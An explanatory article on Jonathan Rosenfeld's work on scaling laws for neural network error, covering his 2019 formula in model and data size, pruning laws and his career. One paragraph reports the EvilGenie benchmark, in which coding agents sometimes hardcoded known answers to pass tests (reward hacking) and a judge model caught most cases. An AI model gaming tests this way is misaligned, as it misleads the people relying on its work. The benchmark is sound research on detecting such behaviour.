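# Jonathan Rosenfeld's early work on predicting neural network error across model and data sizes

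## Who Jonathan Rosenfeld is and the problem he worked on

Jonathan Rosenfeld is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As a doctoral student there, he studied how large a neural network must be, and how much data it needs, to bring its error down to a given level. Neural networks are the programs behind most of today's AI. Large ones are expensive to train, so a developer can usually afford many small training runs but perhaps only one big one, and would like to predict the big one's result before paying for it. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and his colleagues proposed a formula that makes this prediction from the small runs. Such formulas are now called scaling laws, which are empirical rules that relate a network's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it.

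A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters. Training means running the network on examples with known answers, called the training data, and adjusting the parameters slightly each time to bring its outputs closer to those answers. The model size, *m*, is the number of parameters, and the dataset size, *n*, is the number of training examples (or words, for text).

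A network can do well on its training data by memorizing them, so researchers keep some examples back as test data and measure the error there, which is called the generalization error. For image labels, it is the share of wrong answers. Language models give a probability for every possible next word, and their error is usually measured by cross-entropy loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the test text. A model that gives the right word a probability of one quarter scores about 1.39 on that word, and a probability of one scores zero.

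Two networks with the same *m* can still differ considerably. Networks consist of layers, each feeding the next. Depth is the number of layers, width is the number of units within a layer, and increasing either adds parameters. Whoever trains the network also has to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). So "ten million parameters" is not enough information to train a particular network. Rosenfeld's complaint about earlier work is largely about this gap between a parameter count and a full description of a network.

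### Power laws

Error follows a power law in dataset size when

$$\epsilon(n) = a\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the generalization error and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Suppose a network trained on 1,000 images gets 40% of the test images wrong, and the exponent is −0.3. Ten times the data multiplies the error by $10^{-0.3}$, which is almost exactly one half. So 10,000 images bring the error to 20%, and 100,000 bring it to 10%.

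This relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent sets its slope and $a$ sets its height. Anyone with a few points from small datasets can extend the line to estimate the error for a larger one. The line eventually flattens, though, because some error remains however much data a network gets. A few test labels are wrong, and some inputs are ambiguous.

### What Hestness and colleagues measured

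By 2017 theorists had repeatedly derived power laws relating error to the amount of training data, mostly with exponents of −0.5 or −1. Nobody had broadly checked whether large networks followed such laws on real tasks. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research did this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition.

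They took a network design that was at or near the best known for the task, shuffled the training data, and cut out subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. The largest subset was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out data, then plotted that error against the size of the subset. The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

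| Task | Largest training set | Error measure | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | 4.5 million sentence pairs | share of wrong word pieces | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language modeling by word | 40% of a billion-word corpus | cross-entropy loss | −0.0656 | about 39,000 times |
| Language modeling by character | 4% of the same corpus | cross-entropy loss | −0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
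| Image classification (ImageNet) | 800 images in each of 1,000 classes | share of wrong labels | −0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 11,940 hours of speech | share of wrong characters | −0.299 | about 10 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and ignores any minimum error. Error fell as a power law in all four kinds of task, but much more slowly than theory had suggested. Hestness and colleagues put the usual range of exponents at −0.07 to −0.35 and had no explanation for it. The exponents are not directly comparable across rows because they depend on how one measures error. For example, on the same ImageNet runs, the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell with an exponent of −0.488, well outside the usual range.

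Their most striking claim was that a better network design moved the line down but did not change its slope. Language models with two and with four layers of the same type differed by about 1.5% in accuracy and improved at the same rate as the data grew, and a rather different design, the recurrent highway network, gave nearly the same curve. Changing the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) lowered the character model's error by about 5% at every dataset size and barely changed the slope. Two quite different speech recognizers also had the same slope. If this holds in general, years of design work reduce error only by a constant factor, and moving a model further along the line takes more data.

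The evidence that design improvements leave the exponent unchanged is thinner than the evidence for the power law itself. It comes from a handful of designs each in language and speech. For images, Hestness and colleagues tested only residual networks of different sizes. They hedged accordingly, writing that design improvements "might not improve the power-law exponent". Their handling of the largest training sets was also somewhat circular. When the word model's error began to drift above the power-law line, at about 10% of the corpus, they attributed the drift to poor hyperparameters and tuned until most of the gap closed. That diagnosis may well have been right, but tuning harder whenever a point leaves the line makes the results more likely to fit a power law.

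Hestness and colleagues also described the whole learning curve in three stages. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet this lasted until about 25 images per class, with an error near 99.9%, the random-guess error for 1,000 classes. In the second stage, error falls as a power law as the data grows. In the third, the curve flattens at the irreducible error, which no amount of data or parameters can lower. They observed this last stage only on toy problems, so it remained an expectation for real tasks.

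The best model size for a dataset grew more slowly than the dataset. For word models, it grew roughly as $n^{0.69}$, where $n$ is the dataset size, so doubling the text made the best network about 1.6 times as large. A network of fixed size stopped improving once the dataset was too large for it. A speech recognizer with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

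### Rosenfeld's objection

The 2019 paper describes this study as the closest to its own subject and calls its power laws strikingly consistent. Rosenfeld and colleagues objected that a developer could not do much with them. Hestness's team had shown that error follows a power law in data, but gave no way to predict the error of a fully specified model, or to find the models that follow the power law without heavy computation. They had found theirs by searching through configurations at large scale, which takes the computation that a forecast is supposed to save. Rosenfeld repeated the point almost word for word in his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021).

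This criticism seems right about how much work the search takes, but it is a little unfair to Hestness and colleagues on prediction. They offered a rule for how large the best model should be at each dataset size, and others could use their curves for planning. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) did this by setting a target error for each task and solving for the data needed to reach it. Language needed the most data because its exponents are the smallest in magnitude.

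Nobody could use these curves to predict the error of a model that is *not* the best size for its data, which is the common case in practice. A team may have a fixed dataset and want to know when a larger network stops helping, or may need a model that fits in a phone's limited memory and want to know how much data is worth collecting for it. The leveling-off of the two speech recognizers is directly relevant to such cases, but Hestness and colleagues drew those curves separately and did not connect the height of the plateau to the number of parameters. Rosenfeld and colleagues set out to put *m* and *n* into one formula. They paired it with a scaling policy, a fixed rule for building the larger model from the smaller one, so that the forecast would always refer to a network someone could train.

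### Career

Rosenfeld came to machine learning late, after earning degrees in physics and electrical engineering from the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology, in 2003 and an MBA there in 2011. He completed a master's degree in computer science at MIT in 2019 and a doctorate in 2021. His doctoral supervisor, Nir Shavit, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, co-wrote the 2019 paper with him, Amir Rosenfeld of York University, and Yonatan Belinkov of MIT and Harvard. The thesis builds on that paper and a second one about networks with many of their weights removed, and adds chapters on why such scaling laws hold.

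He then went into industry. The Org's profile *Jonathan Rosenfeld* lists him as head of data science at C2i Genomics and head of product and AI at Earth Force Technologies between 2021 and 2023. He next co-founded Somite, which was incorporated in October 2023 and develops AI models for turning stem cells into tissue for therapies, with diabetes among its targets. The company's press release on BioSpace, *Prof. Jay Shendure Joins Somite Therapeutics as Scientific Co-founder*, lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer. Somite has since changed its name to Cellular Intelligence, as Harvard Medical School has noted, and Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News lists him in the same post under the new name.

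Rosenfeld also holds a position at MIT FutureTech, a group of computer scientists, engineers and economists under Neil Thompson who study what drives progress in computing and AI. The group's *Team* page lists him as "Head of AI", while the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025), in announcing a funding round for Somite, called him head of the Fundamental AI Group at MIT. His work there includes advising, figure design and editing for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

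### Public statements

Rosenfeld has made few public statements about AI outside his papers. The nearest thing to an opinion piece is the first chapter of his thesis, where he complained that the field advances by increasingly expensive trial and error. He wrote that the expense concentrates research in organizations with large resources and slows progress even inside them. It also favors old ideas, because engineers tune chips and software to existing algorithms, so a new algorithm runs badly on them and fewer people try it.

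Safety comes up once in this list, in the point that testing an application for safety problems and social bias gets more expensive as each round of development does. The point doesn't address how dangerous AI systems are or may become.

Rosenfeld thought cheaper chips would not be enough, because demand for computation was growing much faster than hardware was improving. He wanted to be able to predict a neural network's error instead, and compared machine learning to building aircraft before anyone understood lift.

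His group has said more about safety than he has. In a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum seeking a postdoctoral researcher to work with Rosenfeld, FutureTech listed the questions the Fundamental AI Group meant to study. Some continue the work of his thesis, including what the limits of AI performance are and how far away they are. Others apply forecasting to a system's conduct rather than its error, above all whether one can predict that a system is "safe" before training it, and under what circumstances. The notice was written to recruit, and it gives little indication of what Rosenfeld himself expects the answer to be.

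He does have one publication in this area. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a good score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex wrote known answers into its program in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, they did so four, three and two times, respectively. A second language model that judged the finished code caught nearly all the clear cases, and hidden extra tests added little. The best judges are hard to rank because there were only twelve confirmed positives.

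## The 2019 formula for error as a function of model size and data

In most of their experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues scaled models by changing only their width. For image networks, they multiplied the number of units in every layer by the same constant and kept the number of layers fixed. Parameters connect the units of one layer to those of the next, so halving the width leaves about a quarter of the parameters, and the model sizes in the study decrease by factors of four. For language models, they shrank the inner layers and excluded the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) from the parameter count.

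Rosenfeld and his coauthors repeatedly halved the training data to make smaller training sets. For images, they kept each class's share of the data the same. For text, they drew random sentences until they had the right number of words. They used the same test data for every training set size.

All hyperparameters also stayed fixed. ImageNet networks of every size trained for 90 passes over their data, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold after 30 passes and again after 60. This avoids a hyperparameter search at large scale, but settings chosen for the base model may work poorly for a much smaller one.

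### Building the formula

For each dataset, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a network at every combination of several model sizes and several dataset sizes. When they held one size fixed and increased the other, error fell roughly as a power law, then flattened at a level that depended on the fixed size. Error appeared to vary smoothly between the measured points.

They then wrote down five criteria for a formula:

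1. If either the model or the dataset shrinks to nothing, the error equals the random-guess error.
2. For a fixed dataset, error falls as a power law in model size and then flattens.
3. For a fixed model, error falls as a power law in dataset size and then flattens.
4. Each dataset has an irreducible error.
5. The surface is smooth, and error never rises as the model or the dataset grows.

The simplest expression that flattens in both directions is a sum of two power laws and a constant:

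$$e(m,n) = n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast error falls with data and with model size, $b$ converts between the two, and $c$ is the error that remains when both are unlimited. For a fixed amount of data, the middle term approaches zero as the model grows, and error levels off at $n^{-\alpha} + c$. Rosenfeld and colleagues treated $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as constants, though in principle they could change with the two sizes. This additive part of the formula has stayed in use longer than the rest. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 paper for the most widely used form of scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues later popularized.

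The core breaks the first criterion. As the dataset shrinks to nothing, $n^{-\alpha}$ grows without limit, whereas a real network's error stops at the random-guess level. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put the core inside a second function, which they called an envelope:

$$\epsilon(m,n) = \epsilon_0\,\frac{e}{\sqrt{e^2+\eta^2}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the random-guess error. When $e$ is much larger than $\eta$, the fraction is close to one and the error is close to $\epsilon_0$. When $e$ is much smaller than $\eta$, the error is close to $(\epsilon_0/\eta)\,e$, so the sum of power laws comes back, multiplied by a constant. The constant $\eta$ thus marks where a network stops guessing and starts to learn. Multiplying $e$ and $\eta$ by the same number changes nothing, which is why the data term needs no coefficient of its own.

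The paper prints this with complex numbers, as

$$\epsilon(m,n) = \epsilon_0\left|\frac{e}{e-i\eta}\right|, \qquad i=\sqrt{-1}$$

The two versions are equal because the absolute value of a complex number $x - iy$ is $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, so the denominator has absolute value $\sqrt{e^2+\eta^2}$, and $e$ is already positive. The envelope has no theory behind it. Rosenfeld and colleagues called the choice "solely a convenience one" and expected other functions to work as well.

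Others have since solved the same problem differently. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) divided the error's distance from its floor by a power of its distance from the random-guess error, and modeled that ratio as a power law. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a constant to the dataset size before raising the sum to a power, so that at zero data the formula gives the loss of an untrained model.

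Rosenfeld and colleagues chose the envelope for convenience, but it also makes extra data help larger networks more, which later experiments supported. In a plain sum of the two power laws, doubling the data lowers the error by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on 404 language-model runs, with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and found that increasing model and data size together helped more than the sum predicts. The plain sum was accurate in the middle of their grid, but its predictions were off by several percent where model and data size were most out of proportion. Raising the sum to a fitted exponent cut the average prediction error on larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. The 2019 envelope has a similar effect. With the constants fitted to ImageNet, going from half the images to all of them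 lowers the error by 3.2 percentage points for the base network, but by only 1.8 points for one with 1/64 of the parameters.

### A worked example

For ImageNet, the fitted constants are $\alpha = 0.75$, $\beta = 0.61$, $b = 0.76$, $c = 3.63$, $\eta = 18.5$ and $\epsilon_0 = 0.999$. Using them requires a guess about units. The paper defines $m$ and $n$ as counts, but with 1.2 million images $n^{-0.75}$ is about 0.00003, and the formula would give an error of 19% for nearly every network in the study. If $m$ and $n$ are instead fractions of the full sizes (25.5 million parameters and 1.2 million images), the formula gives sensible errors, but this reading is an inference.

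| Network and data | $n^{-\alpha}$ | $b\,m^{-\beta}$ | $e$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the parameters, 1/8 of the images | 4.76 | 4.12 | 12.51 | 56% |
| Full size, all images | 1 | 0.76 | 5.39 | 28% |
| Unlimited size, all images | 1 | 0 | 4.63 | 24% |
| Full size, unlimited images | 0 | 0.76 | 4.39 | 23% |
| Both unlimited | 0 | 0 | 3.63 | 19% |

The 19% is the least trustworthy number in the table because no run's error came near it. Rosenfeld and colleagues described the irreducible error as intrinsic to the dataset, yet they estimated it from one network design with one set of hyperparameters, so it may partly reflect the limits of that design. For four of the six image datasets, the fitted $c$ was practically zero. The runs were probably too small to show where the curve flattens, since a true zero would mean that enough data and parameters remove all error. Lourie and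 colleagues had the same trouble with far more runs. They fitted several scaling laws, each to 128 runs of language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but gave very different irreducible errors.

The paper also approximates the irreducible error as $\epsilon_0 c/\eta$, which is accurate only when $c$ is much smaller than $\eta$. On ImageNet, the approximation gives 19.6%, close to the full formula's 19.2%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it gives a loss of 3.65, compared with about 3.20 from the full formula. The 3.65 is too high to be irreducible, because the same fit predicts a loss of 3.54 for the full-size model.

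### Fit to the measured errors

The study covered six image datasets and three text datasets. The image datasets ranged from a set of 5,640 texture pictures to ImageNet, and the text datasets ranged from 0.9 million words of news to the 100 million words of WikiText-103. The base models had between 0.7 million and 41 million parameters, and the largest was Transformer-XL, a language model. Each dataset had 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size, and the formula had five constants to fit for images and six for text.

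The text datasets needed the sixth constant because their random-guess error is hard to define. On the news dataset, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, assigning every word the same probability would give a loss of about 9.2. The fitted $\epsilon_0$ was 6.1, probably because even a tiny model learns how common each word is, which it cannot do without data. A very small model and a very small dataset then have different starting errors, but the formula allows only one. Rosenfeld and colleagues noted this and saw some resulting deviation on WikiText-103.

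Rosenfeld and his coauthors judged the fit by relative deviation, which is the predicted error minus the measured error, as a fraction of the measured error. For each dataset, they split the runs into ten groups, fitted the constants on nine and predicted the tenth, repeating this for each group. The mean deviation was below 1% on every dataset, and the standard deviation was below 5%. The standard deviation is more informative because predictions that are too high and too low cancel out in the mean.

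The same form also fitted when they changed other things:

- **Depth.** On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added layers instead of widening them, and the fit was about as good. It also fitted published results for EfficientNet, a family of image networks that grow in width, depth and image resolution together, though those results varied only the model.
- **Architecture and optimizer.** On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they tried three network designs and two optimizers in five combinations. The mean deviation stayed below 1% and the standard deviation below 6%.

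These checks support the shape of the formula. They don't show that constants from one design carry over to another, so a developer with a new design needs a new set of small runs. In his thesis, Rosenfeld also concluded from the depth experiment that error depends on width and depth separately, not on the parameter count as such. $m$ is therefore best read as a position along a particular scaling policy.

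### Predicting large runs from small ones

Predicting the error of a held-out run is easier when the fit includes runs of similar size than when the held-out run is larger than all of them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues later showed that the exponent that best fits the measured curve may not predict best at larger scales. For one image network, exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fit the curve almost equally well. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave much better predictions for larger amounts of data. They complained that the literature often lacked tests at larger scales, though Rosenfeld and colleagues had run such tests in 2019.

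In their main test, they fitted the constants using only runs with at most 1/16 of the full model's parameters and 1/8 of the full dataset, then predicted the error of every run that exceeded both limits. On the ImageNet grid, they used 20 small runs to predict 6 large ones. If training compute is proportional to $m \cdot n$, as they assume, the 20 small runs together took about 2% of the compute of the one full-size run.

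| Dataset | Mean relative deviation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

At an error of 28%, a relative deviation of 4.5% is about 1.3 percentage points, and a forecast whose deviation is one standard deviation above the mean would be off by 2.6 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a large run is worth paying for, but not to choose between two designs whose errors differ by one point.

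The text result looks much better than it is, because most of a language model's loss is irreducible. According to the fitted formula, more data or parameters could remove only about 0.34 of the full-size model's loss of 3.54. A standard deviation of 1.7% is about 0.06 of loss, or roughly a sixth of that removable part.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also repeated each fit from ten random starting points and found almost no effect on the forecast. This shows that their procedure settles on the same constants, but other constants might fit the small runs nearly as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for such alternatives using an additive law with five constants. In four published sets of training runs, fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 on the computation needed to reach a given loss. Part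 of the spread arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed by a factor of about 75. These extrapolations extended to 300 times the computation of the largest run in the fit, compared with 128 times for the full-size runs of 2019. The findings don't change the measured accuracy of the 2019 forecasts, but that accuracy is weak evidence for forecasts at much larger scales.

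### Two design rules

With a formula in both sizes, a developer can work out when a larger network stops being worthwhile for a fixed dataset. Choose a threshold $T$, say 10, and call the network large enough once its own term in the core is $T$ times smaller than the data term. Setting $n^{-\alpha} = T\,b\,m^{-\beta}$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m_{\max} = (bT)^{1/\beta}\, n^{\alpha/\beta}$$

For the full ImageNet dataset, $n = 1$ and $m_{\max} = 7.6^{1/0.61}$, about 28 times the size of the base model, or roughly 700 million parameters. The predicted error at that size is 24.7%, compared with 28% for the base model and 24.3% for a model of unlimited size. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest ImageNet network in the study was the base model.

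The same reasoning gives the most data a model of fixed size can use, $n_{\max} = (T/b)^{1/\alpha}\, m^{\beta/\alpha}$, which is about 31 times the size of ImageNet for the base model. The paper prints $1/(bT)$ instead of $T/b$. That version works only if $T$ is set to one tenth for this limit, because the model term now has to be the larger one. With $T = 10$, it would put the limit at 7% of ImageNet.

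The other rule concerns cost. For a fixed number of passes over the data, training computation grows in proportion to $m \cdot n$. To find the cheapest way to reach a given error, hold $n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta}$ constant and minimize $m \cdot n$. At the minimum, making the model 1% larger and making the dataset 1% larger must lower the core by the same amount, since both cost the same. This gives

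$$\alpha\, n^{-\alpha} = \beta\, b\, m^{-\beta}$$

For the ImageNet base model, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.46, so the network is somewhat too large for its data. According to the formula, a network two thirds the size, trained on 37% more images, would reach the same error using 8% less computation. The rule also implies that the best model size grows as $n^{\alpha/\beta}$, or $n^{1.23}$ on ImageNet, which is slightly faster than the dataset grows. This is an early compute-optimal rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived it in half a page of their discussion and did not train any networks to test it.

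Rosenfeld and his coauthors also thought the formula could help in the search for better network designs. Researchers often compare candidate designs at a small size and scale up the best one, but the ranking can change with size. Fitting the formula to each candidate's small runs would let researchers compare predicted errors at the size they want to use.

### Where the forecasts fail

The forecasts were poor when the small runs were close to random guessing, because the error hardly changes there and so carries almost no information about $\alpha$ or $\beta$. This happened on three of the smaller image datasets (textures, aircraft and human actions). On textures, the fitted formula gives an error of 92% for the base network with an eighth of the images, while random guessing would give 98%. Forecasts were also unstable with too few runs. The fit needs at least two model sizes and two dataset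 sizes, and at least as many runs as constants to fit.

On the human-action dataset, the error of the largest networks rose slightly again. Their training error did not, the usual sign of overfitting, or memorizing the training data. The formula cannot reproduce this rise because the error it predicts only falls as models grow. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested using the formula to avoid model sizes at which more parameters bring no benefit and such a rise might begin.

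The fixed hyperparameters are the more serious limitation, and Rosenfeld and his colleagues acknowledged that they had demonstrated the formula only in that case. Small networks are the hardest to tune. Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameter settings at random and found that 7.9% of them came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only four settings at each size, no scaling law was visible, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. The smallest ImageNet networks in the 2019 paper had about 6,000 parameters, and each was trained with a single setting.

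This is compatible with the good fits of 2019, because Rosenfeld and colleagues were predicting the error of networks trained with one fixed recipe, and any error the recipe adds is included in their measurements. But if the recipe suits the smallest networks worst, their errors are too high and the fitted curve probably falls too steeply. The forecast also doesn't cover a large network that a developer has retuned. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjectured that hyperparameters could follow their own scaling policy, as width does, and left this to future work. Videau and colleagues trained their models with such a policy, which sets the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from the model size and the amount of data.

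## Pruned networks and the question of why the laws hold

The 2019 formula covers networks trained at their final size. Developers also make small networks by pruning, which means training a larger network and then removing many of its weights (the parameters that connect one unit to another). In *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2021), Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues looked for a scaling law for pruned networks. Earlier work had found that pruning can remove between half and four fifths of a network's parameters without raising its error. But to find the smallest network that stays below a given error, a developer had to prune many networks of different widths and depths and compare the results.

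### Iterative magnitude pruning

The paper studies a standard method called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, wherever in the network they are.
3. Reset the remaining weights to the values they had after ten passes over the training data.
4. Train from there to the end, then return to step 2.

The density, $d$, is the fraction of weights that remain, so it is $0.8^k$ after $k$ rounds. That is about 11% after ten rounds and about 0.013% after forty. Each round requires almost a complete training run, so reaching 11% takes roughly ten times as much computation as training the network once.

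The first rounds barely change the error. After that, error rises as a power law as density falls, and finally it levels off again. Rosenfeld and colleagues described all three regions with one formula:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_{np}\left[\frac{d^2 + p^2\,(\epsilon_{up}/\epsilon_{np})^{2/\gamma}}{d^2 + p^2}\right]^{\gamma/2}$$

Here $\epsilon_{np}$ is the error of the unpruned network, $\epsilon_{up}$ is the error at the upper plateau, $\gamma$ is the steepness of the power law between the plateaus, and $p$ is the density near which the curve bends into the upper plateau. A hypothetical network with $\epsilon_{np}$ = 8%, $\epsilon_{up}$ = 80%, $\gamma$ = 1 and $p$ = 0.01 would have an error of about 8% at full density, 11% at a density of 0.1, 57% at 0.01 and 80% at 0.001.

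Between the plateaus, the formula simplifies to roughly $\epsilon_{up}\,(p/d)^{\gamma}$, which does not depend on the unpruned error. This fits the paper's finding that the formula needs no separate term for dataset size. A network trained on fewer images starts from a higher plateau, but once pruned far enough it has about the same error as one trained on the full dataset.

### Trading depth, width and density

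To extend the formula to a whole family of networks, the team plotted the combinations of depth and density that gave the same error. On logarithmic axes these formed straight lines, except among the densest networks, and so did the combinations of width and density. A straight line on such a plot means that a product of powers stays constant. With $l$ for the number of layers and $w$ for the width, the product is

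$$m^* = l^{\phi}\, w^{\psi}\, d$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted constants. Rosenfeld and his coauthors called it the error-preserving invariant. Pruned networks with the same $m^*$ have the same error, even if one is narrow and fairly dense and another is wide and almost empty. If $\psi$ were 1.5, for example, doubling the width would multiply $w^{\psi}$ by 2.8, and the density could fall to 35% of its former value at no cost in error.

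Replacing $d$ with $m^*$ gives a joint formula with five constants, $\epsilon_{up}$, $\gamma$, $\phi$, $\psi$ and a rescaled $p$. The main test used pruned residual networks on two image datasets. The 4,301 networks on CIFAR-10 covered 8 to 98 layers, seven widths and seven dataset sizes, while the 274 on ImageNet all had 50 layers. On both datasets, the mean relative deviation was below 2% and the standard deviation below 6%.

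Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that noise could explain much of the remaining deviation, because CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in random seed varied by 3.4%. But they compared the formula's predictions with the average of three runs, which should cut the random variation to about 2%, so most of the 5.8% deviation on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the formula itself. The fit is still good for a formula with five constants. The 4,301 points come from only 152 pruning sequences, but the fit doesn't need all of them. When the formula was fitted to 15 randomly chosen sequences, its accuracy over the full set varied by less than one percentage point from draw to draw.

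### Which network to prune

Researchers usually report how far they can prune a network before its error exceeds the unpruned level. According to the joint formula, they could reach the same error with a smaller network by training a larger one, whose error is lower than necessary, and pruning it past its plateau until the error rises to the target. Li and colleagues had already recommended training large and then compressing for language tasks. The 2021 paper adds that, for the CIFAR-10 networks, the starting network can be too large.

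The reason is that the number of weights in a residual network grows as $l\,w^2 d$, while error depends on $l^{\phi} w^{\psi} d$. If $\psi$ is below 2, widening the network adds weights faster than pruning at equal error can remove them. The made-up network above shows the effect. Suppose that $\psi$ is 1.5, the target error is 8.2%, and wider versions have somewhat lower unpruned errors:

| Width | Unpruned error | Density at which error reaches 8.2% | Weights left, relative to the unpruned base network |
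|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.44 | 44% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.066 | 26% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.0063 | 40% |

On the real CIFAR-10 networks, the predicted minimum number of weights was within 25% of the measured one.

The formula takes the unpruned error as an input, so a developer has to either train every candidate network once or estimate its error. The 2019 formula could provide the estimate, but its errors would carry over. On CIFAR-10, constants fitted to four small networks predicted the error of larger ones with a mean deviation below 7%. Forecasts from small networks were unstable on ImageNet, because error often dips slightly below its unpruned level in the first rounds of pruning and the formula treats that stretch as flat.

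The advice to train large and prune also ignores the computation used in training, since it counts only the weights that are left. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, took part of that computation into account. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), removed half of its parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion. The result always beat a network of the same final size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. When the network trained from scratch also got 250 billion, the outcome depended on the pruning method. Removing individual weights by the best method gave an average of 68.1% on eight benchmarks, against 67.2% from scratch. Removing whole layers gave 64.4%, against 66.2% from scratch. Most of the pruned models' tokens went through a network almost twice the size, so training from scratch would probably compare better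 if both used the same amount of computation.

### Later laws for sparse language models

Retraining after every round is too expensive for large language models, so later researchers removed weights during a single training run. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, did this in 160 runs of vision and language models and fitted

$$L = \left(s\,d^{\,k} + s_0\right) m^{-\beta} + (n_0/n)^{\alpha} + c$$

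where $L$ is the loss, $m$ is the number of remaining weights, $n$ is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. Density changes the model-size term by the same factor at every size, so size and density can still be traded at a fixed rate, much as in the 2021 invariant. But this law needs no unpruned error, and it extrapolated better. It came close to the measured loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model pruned to a quarter of its weights, which had nearly seven times as many remaining weights as any model in the fit. It also covers a much narrower range, since the lowest density in the fit was 12.5%, and it has no upper plateau.

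In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) expressed the effect of density as a single multiplier on parameter count. A language model with half its weights removed performed like a dense model with 87% of the original parameters, and one with three quarters removed performed like a dense model with 62%. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) predicted such multipliers from how well a compressed format reproduces random numbers, both for pruning and for storing weights with fewer digits. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used the ordinary formula for dense models, with no term for density, and entered the average number of parameters during training. Its predictions were off by 0.016 of loss on average. They name the 2021 paper as one of the two studies closest to theirs, but note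 that it covered only small image networks.

The general idea of an effective size that combines parameters and density has therefore held up well, though simpler formulas have replaced the specific one from 2021. The invariant's free exchange of depth for width looks doubtful for language models. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 published training runs to fit a loss formula that adds separate terms for depth and width, each falling roughly in inverse proportion. In such a formula, extra layers can't make up for a network that is too narrow, because they don't reduce the width term. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since the invariant describes image networks after heavy pruning and the additive law describes dense language models.

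The invariant also does not imply that layers can be safely cut from a finished network, because the networks of different depths in the 2021 study were trained separately. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), removing 20% of the layers left a language model unable to solve any of the competition mathematics or programming problems within the allowed number of attempts. Removing 30% of another model's experts (parallel blocks, of which only a few process each token) reduced the number of programming problems it solved only from 148 to 146.

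A single error figure can hide differences between tasks. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of pruned language models separately for mathematics, code and question answering. As density fell, the losses on mathematics and code followed a common curve whose scale depended on the model. The loss on question answering did not, and mild pruning sometimes improved performance on it.

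### Three sources of error

The 2019 and 2021 formulas describe how error behaves without explaining it. In his thesis, Rosenfeld compared them to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which came before Newton's explanation, and proposed three places where error could come from:

- Realizability error arises when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. A chain of straight segments, for instance, never matches a smooth curve exactly. This error shrinks as the network grows.
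- Uncertainty error arises because the training examples are a random sample. A different sample would have produced a different network, even if both networks fit their own examples perfectly. This error shrinks with more data.
- Learning deficiency is a failure of training itself. The network could fit the examples, but the training procedure doesn't get it there.

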